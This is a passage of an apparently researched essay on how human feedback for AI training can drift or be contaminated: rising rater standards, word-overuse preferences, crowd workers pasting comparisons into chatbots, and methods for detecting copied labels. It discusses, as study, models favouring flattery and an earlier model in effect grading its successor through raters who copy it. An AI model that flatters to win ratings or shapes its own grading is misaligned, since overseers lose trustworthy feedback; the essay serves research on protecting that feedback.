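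The votes follow this pattern. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. It rose in all 14 pairs that people judged often both early and late, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Yet when voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often in August as in January.

The increase appeared among both returning voters, at 1.90 points a month, and newcomers. First-time voters were 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers for each month later that they arrived. Recruiting new raters every month would therefore not have stopped the standard from drifting, because people who are new to one system are not new to AI in general.

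Chen and colleagues attribute the drift to experience with better models in general. Voters who had just seen a strong model on the site did not judge the next pair differently, which suggests a slow adjustment rather than a brief reaction to the contrast. But the study did not measure what else these voters had used. The average quality of the models on the site rose almost perfectly linearly, so anything else that grew steadily would fit the votes equally well. The log also identifies voters by network address, which several people may share, and it contains no text. Harder prompts could explain part of the rise, although controlling for language, difficulty and length reduced it only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month.

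If better AI raised people's standards, that counts as influence by Carroll's definition, since it would not have happened without AI. No single system would have caused the change, though, and it would have made raters harder to please, which many people would welcome.

The steady ranking is only partly reassuring. A growing taste for flattery would help some strong models and hurt others, and an average over all pairs could hide both effects. The ranking was also less steady in the early months of the data, when there were few votes and the stronger model's share of wins fell by as much as 9.4 points before levelling off.

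Uniform drift can at least be corrected. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include a given model and subtracted it from the votes on that model. This cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Developers who pool thumbs ratings from different years could keep collecting ratings of a few unchanged models and correct for drift in the same way. But the correction subtracts the same amount from everything, so it can't remove a selective shift. Chen and colleagues also advise against discarding the drift, because users' needs may really have grown. They recommend reporting one score against a fixed standard and another against the current one. Developers could sensibly use an old panel in a similar way, comparing its judgments with new ones and investigating where they differ, without treating either set as correct.

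### From people's words to their tastes

People who have never used a model could still pick up its habits through shared culture. The best-documented habit is the overuse of certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) investigated whether feedback from human raters caused it.

Researchers gave the first halves of almost 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020 to a small Llama model before and after training on human preferences, and had each version write the rest. The later version used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often and "underscore" almost 30 times as often. The researchers then made 30 pairs of abstracts with the same content and similar length, one with many of the words the later version favoured and the other with few. They recruited 400 people in countries where AI companies often hire raters, mostly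 in Africa, and asked which abstract in each pair they preferred.

The versions with more of these words won 52.4% of the time, a lead of about a tenth of a point in Bradley-Terry terms. Juzek and Ward argue that training can turn such a slight preference into a conspicuous habit. But the preference itself is uncertain. Their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. A second analysis accounts for differences between people and between texts, but it tests whether the figure differs from zero rather than from 50%. Its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, which is not statistically significant.

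The experiment also can't show that AI gave people this taste, because it did not vary how much AI text participants had read. Juzek and Ward suggest that younger people may favour such words, or that raters skimming an unfamiliar subject take them as a sign of quality. Most of the words were already becoming more common before chatbots arrived.

One result does hint that exposure to AI affects people's preferences, but by turning them against its habits. When the wordier version contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. They may have recognised the word as typical of AI and disliked it. The researchers had not planned this comparison and say that it needs more data.

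Changes in how people write are much easier to demonstrate. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) compared 37,760 research papers on language technology from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Of the words used in both periods, 13% had changed significantly in frequency. Some of these changes reflected new topics, but writers had also moved from "use" towards "utilize" and from "good" towards "comprehensive". When the researchers had GPT-3.5 polish 3,000 older passages, it made many of the same substitutions, which points to AI as the source.

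None of this has to involve a change of taste. An author who pastes in a chatbot's "utilize" changes the written language even without coming to like the word. A reader may come to like it and never write it, and only that liking would bias a rating. Speech is somewhat better evidence of a personal habit, because speakers have to produce the words themselves unless they are reading from a script. Juzek and Ward cite two teams, led by Geng and by Yakura, that have looked for the influence of language models in speech. But even someone who has picked up a word may not rate answers higher for containing it.

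Miletić and Falk also had twenty researchers in the field compare original passages with polished ones. On the whole, the researchers found the polished versions clearer and more exciting, but in interviews afterwards five of them were generally negative about AI writing. People can therefore prefer a style in a blind comparison even when they say they dislike it, which is another reason not to rely on the stable statements in PRISM-X. The ratings come from a single point in time, so they don't show that exposure had made anyone like the style.

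Standards can also change through institutions. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that AI-generated text is already affecting the criteria people apply to scientific papers about AI. The written instructions raters share could shift in the same way.

### Looking for the effect of exposure itself

The missing evidence is an experiment that randomly varies people's exposure to AI and then measures how they rate answers. Several studies have done part of this. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) found that people who used AI writing tools every day were more comfortable reading AI-generated text as it appeared, and that frequent users trusted it more. The difference in comfort was tiny, and people who already liked such text may have been more likely to use the tools.

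Random assignment removes that ambiguity. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which people who had shared their feelings with an AI system became more likely to choose AI over a human for the next such conversation. The researchers worried that the effect might fade quickly, so they then ran a month-long study with OpenAI in which people talked to an AI system every day. People's preferences about whom to confide in are important, but someone can prefer talking to AI without becoming a worse judge of its answers.

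*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) is closer to a study of ratings because it tracked people's preferences over 20 daily sessions. It randomly assigned them to models adjusted to seek or avoid a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues summarise this work as showing that repeated exposure to a relationship-seeking model can create emotional attachment and shift people's views on whether AI is conscious. However, a change in preference over 20 sessions could reflect growing familiarity with one model rather than a new standard for judging all models.

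Chen and colleagues describe the experiment that would settle the matter. Researchers would expose people to stronger or weaker AI on similar tasks, have everyone rate the same saved pairs of answers, and follow up to see how long any effect lasted. To study flattery, they could assign people to a flattering assistant, a candid one or none, and include pairs whose answers differ mainly in how much they flatter. Each person would rate the pairs before and after. This would show how far tastes shift and in how many people. The number of people matters because a selective shift may have to reach a large share of raters before it changes what training rewards.

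Such an experiment would have to be large. When PRISM-X participants both scored and ranked the same four conversations, their favourite was the same by both methods only 68.8% of the time, so a change in one person's choice is often just noise. If months of flattery shifted people's choices by 2.4 percentage points, the size of the word preference, each group would need to make about 6,800 independent choices for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

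A cheaper first step would be to have PRISM participants re-rate the answers they rated in 2023, mixed with new ones so that they could not easily work from memory. Without an unexposed group, this would show whether ratings had changed but not whether AI influence had caused the change. But it would test the ratings themselves. If people rated flattering answers much as they had two years earlier, any influence would have to be small or offset by an opposite change that would have happened anyway.

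## Raters who use AI, and training text written with its help

A rater can pass on a chatbot's preferences without adopting them. Suppose a developer pays someone who has never used its assistant to compare the candid and flattering answers about the café. She is in a hurry, so she pastes both into a chatbot, asks which is better and submits its answer as her own. If the chatbot favours flattery, the reward model learns to favour it too, even though her own preferences haven't changed. A separate pool of raters doesn't prevent this, and neither does a new rater for each episode, because the new rater may use the same chatbot. If that chatbot is an earlier version of the system in training, the earlier version is in effect helping to grade the later one.

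### How many raters ask a chatbot

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave an early estimate of how often crowd workers use AI. Around 1 June 2023, 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, summarised medical abstracts for a dollar each. A classifier trained to recognise ChatGPT's summaries flagged between 33% and 46% of the 46 summaries, depending on the confidence threshold. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up run on Prolific the next month, put the figure at about 30%. Asking workers not to use a chatbot and showing them the abstract as an image reduced it from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used one helped little, because only 11 of the 31 who showed clear signs of it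 admitted it.

Both studies had people write summaries because the task is laborious for a person but easy for a chatbot. Choosing between two answers takes one click, so a rater has less to gain from a chatbot's help, although she still has to read both answers.

The latest figures, from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), cover many kinds of task and rest on direct observation. For the study, 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT every week donated their chat histories and work records. The researchers looked for chats that took place during a task and had a language model judge whether ChatGPT had contributed to the response. They found that it had contributed to 1% of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, with no detectable increase over time. Yet 68% of the workers had submitted a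 response with ChatGPT's help at least once, and 5% of them accounted for 64% of the cases.

About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, so roughly one submission in 200 had help with the kind of response a preference label requires. The true rate could be higher, because three quarters of these workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers didn't collect. It could be lower, because the sample left out people who rarely use ChatGPT.

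Estimates from text detectors are much higher. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) puts the share of AI-generated answers in surveys since 2022 at about 30%, but such detectors make many mistakes. AI use also varies by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in summer 2025. Based on copying, pasting and workers' own admissions, 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk appeared to have used AI. Some of the Mechanical Turk participants may not have been separate people, since 40.8% had closely related internet addresses.

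There are reports of contractors using AI to train commercial assistants, but no measured rate. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that several had lost their jobs over it. A fuller summary, International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, says that some of these projects involve more than 10,000 people and quotes one contractor as saying that colleagues used AI "all the time". Some contractors score real ChatGPT conversations for qualities including sycophancy. If they rely on a chatbot's answer, they apply the chatbot's standard for flattery instead of their own. Sehgal and colleagues found AI help more likely in longer and better-paid tasks, so the 1% figure may not apply to this work.

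*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers who collect human data, mostly specialists in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had seen signs of AI use. Most of those 44 had expected it, and six kept the suspect answers without marking them. People who worry about AI use were probably more likely to respond, but some of the 56 who saw no signs of it may have missed them, since the most experienced researchers reported it more often.

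The survey covered written answers, where phrasing can reveal chatbot use, but a rater who only clicks on the better of two answers leaves no phrasing to check. Prolific's optional detector for AI help covers only open-ended questions. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers were paid for 99.6% of their AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions clearly forbade AI and a payment decision had been made.

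### Agreement without independence

Copying from an AI model makes raters agree more, so a developer who can't detect copying can't rule it out by checking whether raters agree. OpenAI checked for agreement when it screened InstructGPT's contractors against its own researchers. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) found in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* that, on several tasks classifying tweets and news articles, ChatGPT's labels agreed with one another more than those of crowd workers or trained annotators did.

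Suppose a rater who works alone picks the better of two answers 70% of the time, a chatbot picks it 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Two raters who work alone agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of comparisons. Two who copy the chatbot always agree, though each is right less often. If 30% of a large pool of raters copy the chatbot, average agreement rises from 58% to 60% while average accuracy falls from 70% to 67%.

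Screening raters for agreement would then make the ratings less reliable. In this pool, a copier agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 68% of the time and an honest rater only 57% of the time, so a developer who dismissed the raters who agreed least would mostly dismiss honest ones. Copying also distorts majority votes, because if two of three raters copy the chatbot, its verdict is always the majority verdict.

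The chatbot in this example is worse than a person, but Gilardi and colleagues found ChatGPT about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers. Copying an accurate chatbot would improve each rater's labels, but a second rater who copied it would still add no information beyond the first. When ratings are supposed to record what people like, a chatbot's accuracy on other tasks is irrelevant.

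Testing the finished reward model may not reveal the damage either. In experiments with small models, *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found that between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be corrupted before the reward signal halved. That is reassuring if only 1% of labels come from a chatbot. But the corruption barely changed the results of the usual test, which counts how often the reward model picks the preferred answer of a pair. Labels copied from a chatbot may also do harm at lower shares than careless labels, because they all share the chatbot's errors.

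### Scoring raters against a chatbot's own labels

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) devised a way to find raters who copy from a chatbot without knowing any right answers, in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. Their method builds on peer prediction, which scores people by how much their answers reveal about other people's answers. It also discounts whatever a chatbot could have supplied.

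The developer first has a chatbot label the comparisons, then sorts them into groups by its verdict. One group contains the comparisons in which it preferred answer A, and the other those in which it preferred B. Within each group, the method measures how often a rater agrees with a colleague about the same comparison. It then subtracts how often her verdict on one comparison matches the colleague's verdict on a different one. With z for the chatbot's verdict, the score is

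Σ P(z) × [P(agree on the same comparison, given z) − P(agree across different comparisons, given z)],

where the sum runs over the possible verdicts. If a rater only copies, her answers are the same throughout a group. She matches her colleague equally often whether or not they are judging the same comparison, and the two terms cancel. An honest rater's answers also depend on the comparison itself, so she agrees more often when both are looking at the same one.

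The table applies this to the invented raters above, assuming that A is the better answer half the time and that the developer's chatbot gives exactly the verdicts the copiers submit.

| Pair of raters | Agree on the same comparison | Agree across different comparisons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest raters | 58% | 50.3% | 7.7 points |
| One honest, one copier | 54% | 54% | 0 |
| Two copiers | 100% | 100% | 0 |

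The new score ranks the copiers last, although they rank first by plain agreement. When raters have more than two options, the method also learns from the data which pairs of answers should count as agreement.

In practice, the chatbot's verdicts vary from run to run, and a copier may use a different model from the developer's, so the guarantee depends on how much the developer's labels account for. The strong version of the condition requires that, once those labels are known, a copier's labels reveal almost nothing more about the right answers or about other copiers' labels. If it holds, no form of cheating can raise the score by more than a small amount. Zhang and colleagues tested the condition by having five language models each label the questions three times, and it generally failed. Even two runs of the same model had something in common that a third run did not account for.

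A weaker assumption did hold when the developer used the same model as the copiers. It requires only that, after allowing for the developer's labels, two honest raters have more in common than two copiers do, or than a copier and an honest rater do. This is enough to expose someone who, on each question, either does the work or copies. It doesn't cover a rater who forms her own opinion and then blends it with the chatbot's. The paper treats such blending as impractical, but HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which summarises a New Scientist report, describes a case that sounds quite ordinary, in which an AI trainer began by asking a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines.

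For the main test, the team replaced some raters in two sets of human labels with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4 on every question, some guessed, and some nearly always gave the most common answer. In one dataset, crowd workers judged whether 3,459 social media comments were toxic. The other had 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers, rated from 0 to 4. The figures below give the chance that a randomly chosen original rater scores above a randomly chosen cheater, so 0.5 is chance level. The last column gives the value that the worst tenth of trials fell below.

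| Scoring method | Toxicity | Preferences | Preferences, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Same-minus-different agreement, no chatbot labels | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Same-minus-different agreement, given chatbot labels | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The chatbot's labels add little on toxicity but a good deal on preferences, the kind of data RLHF uses. A developer doesn't need them for every question, because labels for half the questions were nearly always enough to outperform the version without the chatbot's labels.

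The test favoured the method in some respects, because the developer's chatbot was the same model the cheaters copied, and they copied it all the time. Most of Sehgal's workers asked for help only occasionally. However, some of the original raters may also have been cheating, which would make the method look worse than it is.

A low score also doesn't prove that a rater copied. If years of using a chatbot had brought her own tastes into line with its judgments, she would score like a copier even if she never opened it while working. A developer who wanted judgments independent of the model might be glad to identify her, but would be wrong to accuse her of cheating. A high score doesn't show that a rater is right, either. If the same confident answer misleads two honest raters, they earn credit for agreeing, as long as the chatbot didn't make the same mistake.

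### Labels that people and models make together

Unaided raters often judge difficult answers poorly, so forbidding all AI help would make some ratings worse. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared people working alone with people working alongside models. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on public benchmarks. The same annotators then checked three similar batches of comparisons, each under different conditions, and the team trained a reward model on each result.

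| What annotators had | Benchmark average | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus notes written by a language model | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, including search engines and chatbots | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The batches already differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked them, so chance could explain the gain from unaided work, but the gain from the full protocol is too large for that. In a separate comparison, letting language models choose the data without human guidance added only 0.1 points.

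How independent such labels remain depends on the kind of help raters get. Under the full protocol, annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult chatbots but not rely on them entirely, and they made the final judgment themselves. Search results and failed programs are evidence that a persuasive answer can't change. In this respect, an assisted rater may be more independent of the system she is judging than an unaided one. The crowdworkers who believed well-argued misconceptions in Sharma's experiment couldn't look anything up.

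The model's notes are a greater risk. For each comparison, they described the qualities a user would want and gave a guideline for judging that pair. They are in effect rater instructions written by a language model, so the model's biases can spread to everyone who follows them. Annotators edited and verified the notes in the human-labelled data, which is some protection. But the benchmark average combines factual correctness with people's preferences, so it can't show whether the notes also moved the labels towards the model's preferences.

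People also do a smaller share of the work as the dataset grows. After the first stage, Liu and colleagues let reward models and language models sort tens of millions more comparisons with no further human checking. The human labels still influenced the results, because the language models saw similar human-labelled examples before sorting each comparison, and one of the reward models had learned only from human-verified data. Most of the 26 million comparisons in the finished set reflect human judgment indirectly.

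Raters can stay more independent if they record their own judgments before seeing the AI's help. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators compare two possible actions by an AI agent and decide whether either leaks sensitive information or omits something the task needs. They submit their labels, preference and reasons before an AI-generated analysis appears, and they can then revise them. The analysis lists what information each response contains and what appears in only one of them. For the café plan, it might show that only one answer mentions the rent, which would help a hurried rater without telling her which answer to prefer. A developer who kept both versions of each judgment could also measure how much the analysis changed raters' judgments, and in which direction.

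Velutharambath and colleagues found little support for a complete ban on AI help. Of the 120 researchers who gave an opinion, 14 thought it was never acceptable, while 61 would accept it for some purposes, such as correcting grammar or answering factual questions.

### Essays that stop taking sides

A model's habits can also reach later systems through ordinary writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports a study in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini, and 27 of those used it to generate much of their text. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among these heavy users than among people without access. If 20% of the essays written without access were neutral, for example, about 34% of the heavy users' essays would be.

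Access was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot. People with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write, in which case some of their essays would have been neutral anyway. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would have avoided this problem. Another limitation is that a different language model, GPT-4o, classified which essays were neutral.

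A second experiment in the same study avoids the self-selection. The researchers took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, along with the expert feedback each student had received. They gave both to three language models and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The models changed the meaning more than the students did, and they moved different essays in the same direction. This happened even when the models were told only to correct the grammar. One student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, and the corrected version reversed that claim.

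The study's third part concerns people whose job is to rate. A detector classed 21% of the reviews for a 2026 machine-learning conference as AI-generated, which the conference forbids. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that had one AI-written review and one human review. The AI-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones, and focused more on reproducibility and less on clarity. Both kinds of review covered the same papers, so differences between papers can't explain the gap, but reviewers who hand the work to AI may be more lenient to begin with.

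Text written with AI help can affect later training in several ways. A model trained on more essays that avoid taking sides should produce more of them. Developers may also use AI-assisted writing as example answers. And someone who drafts rater instructions with a chatbot may adopt its tendency toward balance, which raters would then reward.

The study measured the changes in the essays and reviews, but it did not train a model on them or test whether they affect raters, so the effect on later systems is an inference. An effect through instructions has slightly more support, because Liu's annotators worked from guidelines a model had written, but the experiment did not examine whose tastes the labels reflected.

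A more familiar worry is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of other models lose much of their ability. According to HuffPost Greece, Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham thinks this probably isn't happening in practice, because even 10% human data is enough to prevent it. But enough human data to prevent collapse might not remove a shared leaning. With the invented figures above, if a quarter of new essays came from heavy users and the rest from people writing unaided, the share of neutral essays would still rise from 20% to about 23%.
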